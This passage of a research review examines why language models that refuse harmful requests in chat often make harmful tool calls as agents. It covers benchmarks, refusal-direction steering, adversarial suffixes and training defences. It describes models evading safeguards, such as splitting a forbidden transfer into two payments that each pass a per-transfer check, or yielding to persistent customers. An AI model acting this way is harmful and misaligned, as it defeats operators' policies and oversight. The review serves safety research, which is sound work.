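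Yu and colleagues also ran the tool in two settings, one that blocked forbidden transfers and one that allowed them. On the requests that needed arithmetic, Llama attempted a forbidden transfer in 82% of cases but completed one in only 41%. They interpret the difference as harm hidden by outside controls, but they measured completed transfers in the setting without blocking, so controls can't explain the lower figure.

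Their example of a $2,000 transfer has a similar problem. The model tried to send the full amount in the setting with blocking but split it into two $1,000 payments in the other. Yu and colleagues had turned off the randomness and say the model saw the same information in both settings, so its first call should have been the same. Something else may have differed between the two setups.

The split payment is still a useful example, because each half was within the limit and a rule that checks each transfer separately would have allowed both. The study covers only one task and two older open models, so it can't show how common this behaviour is.

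### Newer models and persistent users

More recent work has found the same weakness in models that can interpret images. *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (2026) tested such models with and without tools on three safety benchmarks. Both open and proprietary models refused harmful requests less often when they used tools. The researchers think the original request becomes less prominent as tool results accumulate. Repeating the request and image just before the final answer restored some of the refusals.

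*TACT-Bench* (Hashemi Rad, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested six models, including three from 2026, as customer service agents for a shop. Each agent had the shop's policy and 33 tools. GPT-5.6 Sol played a customer who could not see the policy and kept negotiating for something it banned, such as a new gift card sent to an unapproved email address. In a harder version, the customer first made an unrelated, legitimate request in the same conversation.

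The researchers also tried two defences. One applied fixed checks to each proposed action, using its arguments, the database and earlier tool results. The other had a language model read the policy and the whole conversation before approving the action. The table shows how often each agent failed.

| Model | Attack alone | After a legitimate request | Attack alone, fixed checks | Attack alone, model as checker |
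|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 28% | 42% | 27% | 25% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 36% | 51% | 29% | 31% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 34% | 51% | 27% | 26% |

The other three models, all open-weight, failed between 42% and 48% of the time on the attack alone, so the newer proprietary models resisted better but not reliably. These rates are somewhat higher than the rates at which agents took a banned action, because an agent also failed if it resisted the attack but didn't complete a permitted alternative that the customer asked for.

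Hashemi Rad and colleagues conclude that the earlier legitimate exchange made the agents more trusting. Conversation length alone does not explain the failures, since GPT-5.6 Sol and Mistral Large 3 failed less often in conversations of similar length that contained only the attack. Losing track of the policy does not fully explain them either, because sending it again before the attack did not help GPT-5.6 Sol or Gemini 3.5 Flash.

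Across all six models, the fixed checks cut the failure rate by 8 percentage points on average and the model-based checker by 9. The model-based checker can detect violations that are apparent only from the conversation, which the fixed checks can miss, but it interfered more with legitimate work. On a combined score that credits a refusal only to the extent that the agent also completes matching permitted tasks, the fixed checks raised results by about 9 points and the model-based checker by only 2. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored slightly worse with the model-based checker than with no defence.

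*TACT-Bench* has no chat version, so it can't show whether the same models would have kept refusing in a text-only conversation. Its results contrast with those of Kothamasu and colleagues, who found that GPT-5.6 Sol refused openly harmful tasks at least 88% of the time, even with tools. The most likely explanation is that those tasks, such as data theft, are recognisable as wrong from the request alone, whereas sending a gift card is wrong only because the shop's policy forbids it. Persistence may also matter, because the customer in *TACT-Bench* kept arguing after a refusal, while the attacker in the other study asked only once.

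## Why refusal weakens inside the model when tools are present

When an agent refuses to share a patient's file but fetches it anyway, it may have missed the harm in the request once it had tools, or it may have detected the harm and made the call regardless. The two cases look the same from outside but need different remedies. Developers have to train a model to notice harm it misses, whereas if the model already detects the harm, the problem is that detecting it doesn't stop the call.

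With open-weight models, researchers can record the numbers inside a model as it runs and change them to see how its behaviour changes. Two studies from autumn 2026 did this with matched requests in chat and with tools. One concluded that models with tools still detect harm but refuse only at a higher level of it. The other concluded that the internal signal behind refusals gets weaker when tools are present.

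### Directions in a model's activations

A model represents each token of text as a list of several thousand numbers, called an activation, and each layer reads and updates these activations. The activation at the last token of the prompt matters most here because the model uses it to choose the first token of its reply, and so whether to open with a refusal, an answer or a tool call.

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, ran 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions through each of 13 chat models. They averaged the activations for each set, at tokens near the end of the prompt, and subtracted one average from the other:

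$$r = \mu_{\text{harmful}} - \mu_{\text{harmless}}, \qquad \hat{r} = \frac{r}{\lVert r \rVert}$$

Here $r$ is the difference of means and $\hat{r}$ is the same direction scaled to length 1. The projection $\hat{r}^\top x$ is a single number measuring how far an activation $x$ lies along that direction. Suppose activations had only two numbers, averaging (5, 2) for harmful instructions and (1, 2) for harmless ones. Then $r$ is (4, 0) and $\hat{r}$ is (1, 0), so an activation of (4, 3) has a projection of 4.

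Researchers test whether a direction affects refusal by changing the model's activations along it. They can remove the direction by computing $x' = x - (\hat{r}^\top x)\,\hat{r}$, which turns (4, 3) into (0, 3). If the model stops refusing, its refusals depended on the direction. They can also add the direction by computing $x' = x + r$, which moves the typical harmless activation from (1, 2) to (5, 2). If the model starts refusing harmless requests, the direction can cause refusals. In patching, they copy a value from one run of the model into another. For example, they can copy the projection from the chat version of a request into the version with tools. If the second run then behaves like the first, the difference between them depends on that value.

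Arditi and colleagues' direction passed the first two tests. Removing it made the models comply with many more harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. The researchers picked each model's direction from many candidates by checking which had these effects, so a difference of means that nobody has checked this way may not control refusal at all.

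Tests that add or remove a refusal direction can mislead even when they succeed. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, built separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal, such as refusals of hate speech and of requests too vague to answer. Many pointed in quite different directions, yet adding any of them raised refusals of harmful and harmless requests in nearly the same way. Adding a direction can therefore show that it pushes a model towards refusing, but not that the model normally relies on it. Removing a direction can instead damage the model's output. According to *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024), later layers may not be able to interpret the altered activation, and one model produced nonsense as a result. A model in that state makes fewer unsafe tool calls only because it can no longer write a valid call.

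Patching gives the cleanest results when two prompts differ in a single word. Gong, Han and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?*, found that Qwen3 8B would call a tool when asked to "write" a function but reply in text when asked to "discuss" it. When they copied one activation from the first prompt into the second, the model called the tool in every held-out case. The average difference in activations between the two kinds of prompt gave a direction that controls whether the model calls a tool. The direction also worked for web searches, database queries and emails. It was less reliable in long customer service conversations, where removing it stopped 37% of calls and adding it produced calls in 70% of turns that had none. A random direction of the same size changed almost nothing. All of these requests were harmless, so the experiment did not directly test refusals.

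### Refusal rates as tools come into view

*Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, by Abel Rodríguez and three colleagues at KU Leuven, examines at which step between chat and tool use models stop refusing. The researchers gave eight open-weight models harmful tasks from AgentHarm under five conditions, keeping the text of each task the same but varying the system prompt, the available tools and a closing instruction. The table gives the share of harmful tasks each model refused.

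| Model | Chat | Agent prompt, no tools | Tools visible, neutral prompt | Tools visible, agent prompt | Told to use the tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 97.1% | 99.0% | 78.7% | 74.4% | 53.7% |
| Qwen3 32B | 96.8% | 96.9% | 81.1% | 73.0% | 29.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 94.1% | 96.3% | 55.1% | 39.5% | 9.6% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 89.2% | 97.4% | 71.5% | 64.2% | 60.7% |
| Ministral 3 8B | 72.5% | 80.6% | 64.2% | 53.5% | 45.4% |
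| Gemma 4 12B | 93.5% | 94.0% | 87.1% | 85.0% | 78.0% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 94.5% | 92.1% | 85.7% | 79.1% | 67.3% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.8% | 98.1% | 88.9% | 82.6% | 79.4% |

The agent prompt describes the model as an autonomous assistant and urges it to carry out requests through tool calls. The neutral prompt leaves out the urging. In both columns headed "tools visible", the model could see the functions the task needed, but the closing instruction was still to answer in ordinary prose.

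Refusal fell by between 15.5 points (Gemma 4 12B) and 84.4 points (Llama 3.1 8B) from the first column to the last. The agent prompt alone made little difference. Making the tools visible, without an instruction to use them, produced between 35% and 88% of the drop with the agent prompt and between 23% and 62% with the neutral one. Refusal in chat did not reliably predict refusal with tools. Qwen3 32B refused slightly more often than Gemma 4 31B in chat, but less than half as often when told to use the tools.

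A judge model scores the replies when no tools are present, and a parser scores them when tools are. When the researchers gave 40 of each model's chat replies to another judge, the two judges agreed on 68% to 95% of them. Scoring errors of that size cannot explain a fall from 94% to 10%, but they could explain part of the smaller drops.

Chat is also a very cautious baseline. The judge counted about 82% of Gemma 4 12B's chat replies to the harmless versions of these tasks as refusals, though more than half of those only mentioned that the model lacked the tools. gpt-oss-20b cited harm when refusing 53% of the harmless tasks. Part of the drop in refusal when tools are present may therefore be a loss of excess caution.

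Models that went ahead with a harmful task usually made progress on it. Rodríguez and colleagues separately tested the models over several turns per task. Refusal rates differed from the single-turn figures by about six points on average, and the runs that called a harmful function met between 46% and 89% of AgentHarm's grading criteria, depending on the model.

### The same harm, a higher threshold

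The researchers then computed a harm direction separately for chat and for tool use, as the difference of means between harmful and harmless requests. They scored how well each direction separated the two kinds of request by the chance that a randomly chosen harmful request has a higher projection onto it than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing scores 0.5, and perfect separation scores 1.

The chat direction scored between 0.81 and 0.95 on chat requests and between 0.76 and 0.91 on requests with tools. The tool direction scored between 0.73 and 0.94 on chat requests. So harm remains detectable when the model has tools, though somewhat less so, and a detector built for one setting works fairly well in the other.

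However, the representation of harm differs between the chat and tool settings. Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. Two chat directions built from different halves of the tasks had a similarity of at least 0.94, as did two tool directions, but the similarity between chat and tool directions was only 0.22 to 0.71.

To test whether different parts of the model were responsible, Rodríguez and colleagues measured how much each neuron in four late layers contributed to the harm projection. They picked out "tool neurons", which contributed more with tools than in chat, and "chat neurons", which contributed more in chat. They then switched off each group by fixing its neurons at their average value on harmless requests. In all seven models with a conventional design, switching off the tool neurons lowered the harm projection on tool requests more than switching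 off the chat neurons did, and the reverse held in chat. Each group also had a larger effect in its own setting than random neurons matched for layer and size of contribution.

Some of this follows from how the researchers chose the neurons, since a neuron picked for contributing more in one setting should matter more there, although they did test on tasks not used for the selection. The pattern was also weaker in Qwen3 8B, where it held in both settings at once for only half of the tasks, and it did not appear in gpt-oss-20b, which routes each token through a subset of its components. When the researchers repeated the test on attention heads, which move information between tokens, they found no consistent split. They also measured the effect on the harm projection, which can change without changing whether the model refuses.

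The central result is that with tools, models rarely refused below a certain harm projection and mostly refused above it, while in chat they refused often at almost any projection. The projection at which a model refused half the time was higher with tools than in chat across the models. For the third of harmful tasks with the lowest projections, refusal rates in the two settings differed by 43 to 98 percentage points. The gap was smaller for the third with the highest projections. On this account, a hospital assistant could register the clerk's request as equally improper in both settings, but decline it in chat and look up the notes when it has a tool, because only a more blatant request would then trigger a refusal.

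The size of the threshold shift is harder to estimate, because five of the eight models refused nearly all the harmful tasks in chat, which put their chat thresholds below every one of those tasks.

A smaller test with private information gave a starker result. In each of its 250 scenarios, a user asks an assistant to send someone's confidential details to a person with no right to them. Llama 3.1 8B refused 99.6% of these requests in chat and 0.4% when told to use the tool. Qwen3 8B refused 86% in chat and none with the tool, although its activations perfectly separated the private requests from the harmless ones. That separation was easy because the harmless requests stated that the message contained nothing confidential. The drop for gpt-oss-20b was too small to distinguish from chance.

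### Refusals that break more easily

Refusals that persist when tools are present are also less robust. Rodríguez and colleagues built a refusal direction from requests the models refused and requests they complied with, then removed it with gradually increasing strength. Among requests refused both with and without tools, the refusals with tools failed at a lower strength in every model where both kinds eventually failed. The researchers treat this as only suggestive, since a direction may fit one setting better than the other.

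They therefore also used adversarial suffixes, which are strings of text added to the end of a request to make a model comply. With the same effort allowed in each setting, suffixes broke 83% of Llama 3.1 8B's refusals with tools and none of its refusals in chat. The figures were 100% with tools and 0% in chat for the 70B version, and 92% and 8% for Qwen3 32B. The two Gemma models were much harder to break, at 20% and 25% with tools and 0% in chat. Ministral 3 8B was fragile in both settings, at 100% with tools and 92% in chat.

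These percentages come from only 8 to 12 requests per model, so each request counts for around ten points. Llama 3.1 8B refused fewer than one task in ten with tools, so the requests it refused in both settings were an unusual selection, presumably among the most blatant. The suffixes also had to produce different outputs, an answer in chat and a function call with tools, and one may be easier to elicit. These differences are unlikely to explain the whole effect, because its direction was consistent across seven models.

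### Counting refusals that do not carry over

*Behavior Beyond Text*, released in October 2026 by Ekagra Gupta, Raj Saha and colleagues, uses a different measure. The researchers wrote 384 harmful and 384 harmless requests about finance, healthcare, education and law. Each request had three versions, for a total of 2,304 prompts: in chat without tools, with tools, and with tools plus wording that put pressure on the model. Another model, Claude Opus 5, judged whether each chat reply was a refusal, and 20 fixed rules determined whether a tool call was forbidden. The rules wrongly flagged 1.4% to 3.4% of runs on harmless requests.

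The measure, called conditioned divergence, looks only at the groups that a model refused in chat. If $\mathcal{T}_R$ is the set of those groups, then for tool setting $m$ it is

$$\Delta_m = \frac{\lvert \{t \in \mathcal{T}_R : \text{unsafe}_m(t)\} \rvert}{\lvert \mathcal{T}_R \rvert}$$

where $\text{unsafe}_m(t)$ means that the version with tools produced a forbidden call. Qwen3 14B refused 75.3% of the 384 groups in chat, which is about 289. In about 150 of those, it made a forbidden call when it had tools:

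$$\Delta = \frac{150}{289} \approx 52\%$$

The model made forbidden calls in about 209 of all 384 groups, so about 59 came from the 95 groups it had not refused in chat, a rate of 62%. A refusal in chat lowered the chance of a forbidden call only from 62% to 52%. For Llama 3.1 70B, the chance fell from 48% to 23%, so chat refusals carried over better in that model. Gupta and colleagues compared separate runs, whereas Cartagena and Teixeira looked for a refusal and a forbidden call in the same run.

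The table shows conditioned divergence without the pressure, over all prompts and then by system prompt.

| Model | Refused in chat | Conditioned divergence | Neutral prompt | Safety prompt | Tool-encouraging prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 75% | 52% | 63% | 39% | 58% |
| Mistral 7B | 44% | 29% | 25% | 23% | 49% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 76% | 23% | 37% | 11% | 25% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 63% | 13% | 25% | 3% | 20% |
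| Command R 7B | 67% | 10% | 8% | 4% | 18% |

Safety wording lowered the figure for every model, sharply for Gemma and hardly at all for Mistral. Encouraging tool use raised it for Mistral and Command R but lowered it for the other three. The pressured wording clearly raised it only for Qwen (to 66%) and Mistral (to 35%), so most of the gap existed without adversarial framing.

Gupta and colleagues designed the measure so that a model that rarely refuses in chat would not distort it. This works only in part, because the models are scored on different sets of requests. Mistral refused about 167 groups and Llama about 292, and a model that refuses only the most obvious cases may be more likely to refuse them again with tools. A model that seldom calls tools, such as Command R, can also get a low figure. The matching is looser than in the KU Leuven study, because the prompts with tools often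 named a tool and the chat prompts did not.

### The weaker signal and what restoring it achieves

Gupta and colleagues followed Arditi and colleagues in computing a difference of means between harmful and harmless chat requests, which they called the refusal direction. They called a request's projection onto this direction its refusal activation. When tools were present, refusal activation fell in four of the five models and stayed about the same in Llama. Lower activation predicted unsafe tool calls in all five, with scores between 0.76 and 0.86, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

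A patching experiment set each tool run's projection to its value in the matching chat run, to test whether the weaker refusal signal causes the unsafe calls.

| Model | Refusals in chat, before and after removing the direction | Signal falls with tools | Prediction score | Unsafe calls reverted by patching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 78% → 94% | Yes | 0.81 | 24% |
| Mistral 7B | 49% → 33% | Yes | 0.76 | 20% |
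| Command R 7B | 68% → 33% | Yes | 0.77 | 34% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 66% → 100% | Yes | 0.79 | 90% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 71% → 59% | No | 0.86 | 13% |

Restoring the signal reverted only a minority of unsafe calls in every model except Gemma, which made only about 39 unsafe calls in this test. In most reverted cases, the model made no call at all. Of the calls the patched models still made, between 80% and 96% were unsafe. So the direction affects whether a model acts far more than which action it chooses.

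The second column gives reason to doubt that the direction controls refusal. Removing a refusal direction should make a model refuse less, but Qwen and Gemma refused more. Removing a random direction hardly changed refusals in any model, so the increase is specific to this direction. Arditi and colleagues also required that removing a direction leave a model's predictions on harmless requests almost unchanged, and only Command R's direction passed that check. Gupta and colleagues chose the layer where the averages for harmful and harmless requests were furthest apart, which does not guarantee that the direction there controls refusal. It is therefore hard to say with confidence that the weaker signal in Qwen and Gemma is a refusal signal.

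The Llama results also need caution because they may depend on which prompts each test used. The model made unsafe calls on 29% of harmful requests in the main experiment, but on 61% before patching and 52% before steering.

Steering, which adds the direction while the model works with tools, reduced unsafe calls. The table gives the strongest setting that left nearly all outputs coherent. The last column is the share of harmless requests on which the model called any tool, a rough measure of whether it still carried out those requests.

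| Model | Unsafe calls on harmful requests | Tool use on harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 54% → 24% | 66% → 48% |
| Mistral 7B | 27% → 1% | 51% → 5% |
| Command R 7B | 12% → 4% | 42% → 40% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 12% → 4% | 39% → 7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 52% → 2% | 93% → 12% |

Steering made Mistral and Llama almost perfectly safe because they almost stopped using tools. Weaker steering worked better for Mistral, cutting unsafe calls from 27% to 17% without reducing harmless tool use. Command R kept using tools but refused 18% of harmless requests, up from 3%. *Before Retrieval Begins* reports similarly uneven effects from steering along a refusal direction taken from text. Tool calling changed in four of seven models, with changes ranging from a 71.4-point fall to an 11.9-point rise.

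### Two names for the same contrast

The two accounts seem to conflict more than their data do. Both groups measured activations at the last token before the reply and built their main direction by subtracting the activations for harmless requests from those for harmful ones. The KU Leuven group called the result a harm direction, while Gupta and colleagues called it a refusal direction.

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found that in three chat models, activations at the last token of the user's text grouped requests mainly by whether they were harmful. At the last token of the whole prompt, a few formatting tokens later, activations grouped requests mainly by whether the model would refuse. To test the difference, the researchers took harmless requests and added a question asking whether the request could cause harm. Steering along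 the harmfulness direction led the models to answer yes, while steering along the refusal direction led them to answer no, the word a refusal would also use.

Both 2026 studies measured at the later position. The models refused most of the harmful requests, so a contrast between harmful and harmless requests at that position also picks up the decision to refuse. Each group checked how similar its direction was to one built from refused and accepted requests. The similarity was 0.69 to 0.86 for Gupta and colleagues, and 0.76 to 0.97 of the highest value that the noise in the data allowed for the KU Leuven group. Harm and refusal therefore overlap heavily at the later position, and neither is clearly the right label for these directions. The two can differ almost completely at the earlier position, where *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) reports a similarity of 0.16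 between them in gpt-oss.

Both groups also saw the projection fall when tools were present. They disagree about what the fall means, and the KU Leuven study has the more informative control. It compared the shift along the harm direction with shifts along 400 random directions in each model, allowing for how much activations normally vary along each. The harm direction ranked between the 26th and 60th percentiles, so it moved about as much as a typical random direction. Tools change a model's activations in many ways at once. Gupta and colleagues used random directions to check the effect of removing their direction but not to check the fall, so their weaker signal may be part of the same general shift.

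The other results fit the threshold account fairly well. If refusal with tools switches on above a certain projection, requests with lower projections should lead to more unsafe calls, and the prediction scores measure this relationship. Llama 3.1 70B had the highest score although its average signal did not fall, so the prediction cannot depend on a fall in the average signal. If the weaker signal were the main cause, patching should also have reverted most of the unsafe calls in most of the models, but it did not.

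Studies disagree about whether tools change the refusal direction itself. Gupta and colleagues found that the directions from chat and tool use were similar in Qwen, Mistral and Gemma (0.74 to 0.80), so tools seemed to weaken a shared signal in those models. The KU Leuven group's highest similarity was 0.71, and its Gemma 4 models scored only 0.22 and 0.25. Different model versions and layers could explain the gap, especially since the KU Leuven group found that the two directions diverge in deeper layers. The only model both groups tested, Llama 3.1 70B, had nearly the same similarity in both studies (0.21 and 0.26).

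The threshold account also has a weakness. It compares requests that have equal projections in chat and with tools, but if tools shift activations generally, equal projections need not mean that the model represents the requests as equally harmful. The apparent rise in the threshold could be partly a change of scale.

Gong and colleagues' work on harmless requests suggests one possible cause of weaker refusal when tools are present. They found that the instructions for formatting a tool call create a strong default to make one. With the full set of tool instructions in the prompt, Qwen3 8B started a call with an average probability of 85% on neutrally worded requests, and it took a word such as "discuss" to override that default. A refusal would have to override it too, so a harm signal strong enough to stop a chat reply might not be strong enough to stop a call. Nobody in these studies tested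 this on harmful requests.

### The format of the tool descriptions

*Tool Specifications Matter* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) narrowed down which part of the prompt matters. The team wrote harmless counterparts to 400 harmful tool-use requests and built a direction from the chat versions. On Llama 3.1 8B, this direction separated harmful from harmless requests with a score of 0.93 in chat and 0.74 with tools. The KU Leuven group reported 0.95 and 0.81 for the same model. The two groups differed in emphasis, with one stressing how much of the signal survives and the other how much is lost.

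Pan and colleagues then changed one part of the prompt at a time in three small models. Describing the model as an agent, explaining how to call tools, and padding a chat prompt to the length of the agent prompt all had small effects. Most of the loss came from the tool schemas. Rewriting the schemas as plain text with the same content raised Llama's score from 0.74 to 0.89. Keeping the format but replacing the meaningful words with invented ones raised it only to 0.78. The pattern was similar in the other two models, so the format seems to matter more than what the tools do.

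They also steered Llama against the average change caused by the schema format. At a moderate strength, its refusals rose from 5% to 48% and its harmful tool calls fell from 95% to 45%. Doubling the strength cut harmful calls to 2.5%, but 78% of the outputs were malformed. Gupta and colleagues found the same trade-off.

Pan and colleagues turned the finding into a safeguard that needs no access to the model's internals. Before acting, the model judges each request with the tools described in plain text, and it receives the real schemas only if it judges the request safe. On average, four models refused 24% of AgentHarm's harmful tasks without a safeguard, 45% when they judged requests with the original schemas in view, and 71% when they judged them with plain text. GPT-5.4 mini was an exception, refusing more harmful tasks with the schemas in view (66%) than with plain text (57%), although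 the plain-text version handled harmful and harmless tasks more accurately overall. The effect of the format may therefore not extend to every commercial model.

### Where in training the difference arises

None of these experiments shows which stage of training produces the difference in refusal between chat and tool use. The KU Leuven group lists pretraining, instruction tuning, safety training, tool-use training and combinations of them as possible sources, and states that its results cannot distinguish between them. Gupta and colleagues also studied only finished models. Pan and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that tool-use training teaches models to associate schemas with acting. This would fit their results and the models' default to calling tools that Gong and colleagues reported.

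Testing whether tool-use training weakens refusals would require giving the same matched requests to copies of one model saved before and after each training stage. If refusals of tool requests were strong after safety training and weakened after tool-use training, developers could change the order of the stages or mix refusals into the tool-use examples. If they were never strong, the gap would lie in the safety training. The KU Leuven group and Gupta and colleagues both turned reasoning off wherever they could, so the answer could differ for models that reason before they act.

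## Whether training on text refusals protects tool use

*Behavior Beyond Text* and other comparisons of finished models show that refusals carry over only partly to tool use. They don't show whether more training on written refusals would help or whether the training has to include tool calls. To find out, researchers have to train a model on one channel and test it on another.

### Measuring the call apart from the answer

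In *Before Retrieval Begins*, released in October 2026, Aditya Nawal, Manit Baser and Mohan Gurusamy ran this test on seven open-weight models with 3 to 12 billion parameters. Each model had one tool, which fetched a web page. Each of 296 harmful requests came with the address of a real page on the subject, and the model had to decide whether to fetch the page before seeing any of it. The researchers returned a stored copy, so every model that made the call read the same text. For comparison, they asked the models to summarise the same pages.

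Nawal and colleagues did not count a call that fetches a public page as harmful in itself, because it is less serious than opening a patient's file and a content moderator might have a good reason to do it. Instead, GPT-4o scored each final answer from 1 to 5, and a score of 3 or more counted as harmful. GPT-4o agreed with a human annotator on 86% of 400 answers.

A model can also give a harmful answer without calling the tool, using what it learned in training. Total harm therefore has two parts:

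$$P(\text{harm}) = P(\text{call})\,P(\text{harm} \mid \text{call}) + P(\text{no call})\,P(\text{harm} \mid \text{no call})$$

The table gives both parts as shares of all the harmful requests.

| Model | Called the tool | Harmful answer after a call | Harmful answer without a call | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 7.8% | 7.8% | 59.5% | 67.2% |
| Granite 3.1 8B | 44.3% | 30.4% | 12.2% | 42.6% |
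| Llama 3.2 3B | 64.2% | 32.8% | 0.0% | 32.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 69.6% | 54.4% | 1.4% | 55.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70.3% | 42.2% | 0.0% | 42.2% |
| Hermes 3 8B | 84.5% | 64.9% | 4.7% | 69.6% |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 89.9% | 78.0% | 0.7% | 78.7% |

Mistral 7B gave harmful answers to 199 of the 296 requests (67.2%), the third-highest total of the seven models. It called the tool on only 23 requests, so counting only tool calls would make it look by far the safest. All 23 of those answers were harmful, as were 176 of the 273 answers it gave without calling the tool.

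A defence can look better than it is when harm moves between channels in this way. Suppose a developer trained Mistral Nemo to stop calling the tool, and it then answered from memory as often as Mistral 7B does. Its tool calls would fall to almost nothing, but total harm would fall only from 79% to about 65%.

The problem was large in Mistral 7B and small in most of the other models. Answers without a call added 11.2 percentage points to total harm on average, but only about 3 points when Mistral is excluded, and nothing in the two Llama models. The totals also depend on what counts as harmful. Requiring a score of at least 4 lowered the average share of harmful answers among those that followed a call from 74.5% to 59.5%, with the largest drops in the two Llama models.

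Whether the models called the tool depended more on what the user wanted done than on the subject. The researchers split 147 of the requests into a topic, an operation (such as explaining how to produce something) and a detail (such as "step by step"), then made each part neutral in turn. Changing the operation shifted the rate of calls by 19 points on average, compared with 8 for the topic and 7 for the detail. When the user asked for protective or educational information on the same harmful topics, six of the models fetched the page at least 99.7% of the time. Mistral 7B did so only 33% of the time, so its low rate of calls on harmful requests was partly due to a general tendency not to use the tool.

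The rewrites changed the meaning of the requests and sometimes made them less natural, so the 19 points do not measure the effect of harmful intent alone. Still, the models evidently took some account of a request's purpose when deciding whether to call a tool. Refusal training teaches the same distinction in text, so it could strengthen this behaviour in tool use.

The study also helps answer a question that *Mind the GAP* left open, which is whether a model that refuses after a forbidden call does so because of the data it read. Nawal and colleagues looked for refusals in the same turn as the call, before the model had seen the page, so the page could not have caused them. They found one in 33.6% of the calls on harmful requests, with rates from 0% in Mistral 7B to 46.6% in Mistral Nemo.

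### Training on written refusals alone

For the transfer test, the researchers fine-tuned each model on 80 harmful requests paired with short written refusals and 80 harmless instructions paired with ordinary answers. The training data contained no tool descriptions, calls or results, and none of its harmful requests appeared in the test. The table shows how often each model called the tool after fine-tuning.

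| Model | Harmful requests, before and after training | Harmless requests, after training |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70.3% → 50.7% | 99.0% |
| Hermes 3 8B | 84.5% → 29.7% | 94.9% |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 89.9% → 28.4% | 95.9% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 64.2% → 28.0% | 80.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 69.6% → 99.0% | 100.0% |
| Granite 3.1 8B | 44.3% → 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 7.8% → 0.0% | 0.0% |

In the first three models, tool calls on harmful requests fell by 19.6, 54.8 and 61.5 points, while harmless use stayed almost unchanged. This is direct evidence that training on written refusals can change how a model uses a tool. In Llama 3.2 3B, calls on harmful requests fell by 36.2 points, but the model also stopped fetching about a fifth of the pages it should have summarised. The other three models broke down. Qwen2.5 repeated tool-call tokens, and Granite and Mistral 7B stopped using the tool entirely.

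This was a pilot, with one training recipe and one random seed per model. The clean result covers only the three models that still worked after training, and a second run with another seed might have left a different three working. The recipe damaged several models, and recipes better suited to each model might have worked on more of them or shown that the smaller gains were due to chance. The result for Llama 3.1 8B is the least secure of the three. In a separate experiment on the same requests, its rate of calls before any defence was 81.1%, compared with 70.3% here, a difference about half the size of the training effect.

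The control for harmless use was also easy, because a request to summarise a page gives a model little reason to refuse. The researchers did not report how the trained models handled protective questions about harmful topics, where over-cautious training would probably do the most damage. They also reported only tool calls after the training, not total harm. Total harm probably fell too, since the models had learned to refuse in text, but Mistral 7B's results show why it needs measuring.

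Training on written refusals did less for a model that could not refuse in words. Zhang, Lu and Li's similar training hardly helped Qwen2.5-Coder when it was forced to answer in code. Nawal and colleagues, by contrast, let their models choose between a call and a written reply. Text training may therefore protect tool use mainly by making the written reply more likely, which would not help if the caller forces a call.

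A steering experiment gives some support to the idea that refusing in text and refusing to call a tool are connected inside the model. The researchers built a refusal direction from conversations without the tool, then pushed each model along it at the moment it decided whether to call. Compared with a push in a random direction, calls fell by 5.8 points in Llama 3.1 8B, by 33.3 in Hermes 3 and by far the most in Mistral Nemo. Among these three models, fine-tuning also had the smallest effect on Llama and the largest on Mistral Nemo. In Qwen2.5, steering raised calls, and fine-tuning failed. The pattern is suggestive, but it rests on four models, and the researchers chose the strength of the push separately for each. Steering was inconclusive for the other three models, because the random push had already driven tool use to an extreme in two of them and Mistral 7B made so few calls to begin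 with.

Written instructions were a weaker defence than the successful fine-tuning. Adding a safety warning to the system prompt and a line discouraging unsafe calls to the tool's description cut the average rate of tool calls on harmful requests across six models from 57.4% to 43.2%. Hermes 3 improved by 35.8 percentage points, while Qwen2.5 got slightly worse. Other studies also found that models kept making many of these calls despite safety wording.

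### Training that includes tool use

Most work on safer agents includes tool use in the training data from the start. *AgentAlign* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) builds its training examples from 240 short chains of abstract actions, such as searching the web and then managing files. The researchers turned each chain into both harmful and harmless instructions, so that a model could not learn to refuse certain tools or sequences outright. A well-aligned model wrote refusals for the harmful instructions, and another model carried out the harmless ones in a simulated environment. With some general tool-use data added, the dataset has 18,749 examples.

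They fine-tuned three small models and tested them on the 176 harmful tasks and 176 harmless counterparts in AgentHarm.

| Model | Refused harmful tasks, before and after | Refused harmless tasks, before and after | Score on harmless tasks, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 8B | 0.0% → 79.5% | 0.0% → 2.8% | 69.1% → 63.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 21.6% → 85.8% | 0.0% → 5.7% | 53.4% → 64.2% |
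| Functionary Small v3.2 | 52.8% → 88.6% | 0.6% → 12.5% | 45.9% → 53.5% |

A prompt telling the models to refuse harmful requests did far less on its own. It raised refusals from 0% to 0.6% in Ministral and from 21.6% to 44.3% in Qwen. The same prompt worked better after the training, raising Qwen's refusals to 97.2%, but Qwen also refused 29% of harmless tasks. A prompt seems to strengthen an existing tendency to refuse more easily than it creates one.

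These gains are larger and more even than those from the 80 written refusals, but the studies cannot be compared directly because they used different models, tests and, above all, amounts of data. The refusals in *AgentAlign* are also text, but the model learns to give them in response to tasks meant for tools, where it would otherwise have started making calls. Leaving out the harmless examples written for Qwen lowered its score on harmless tasks from 64% to about 35%.

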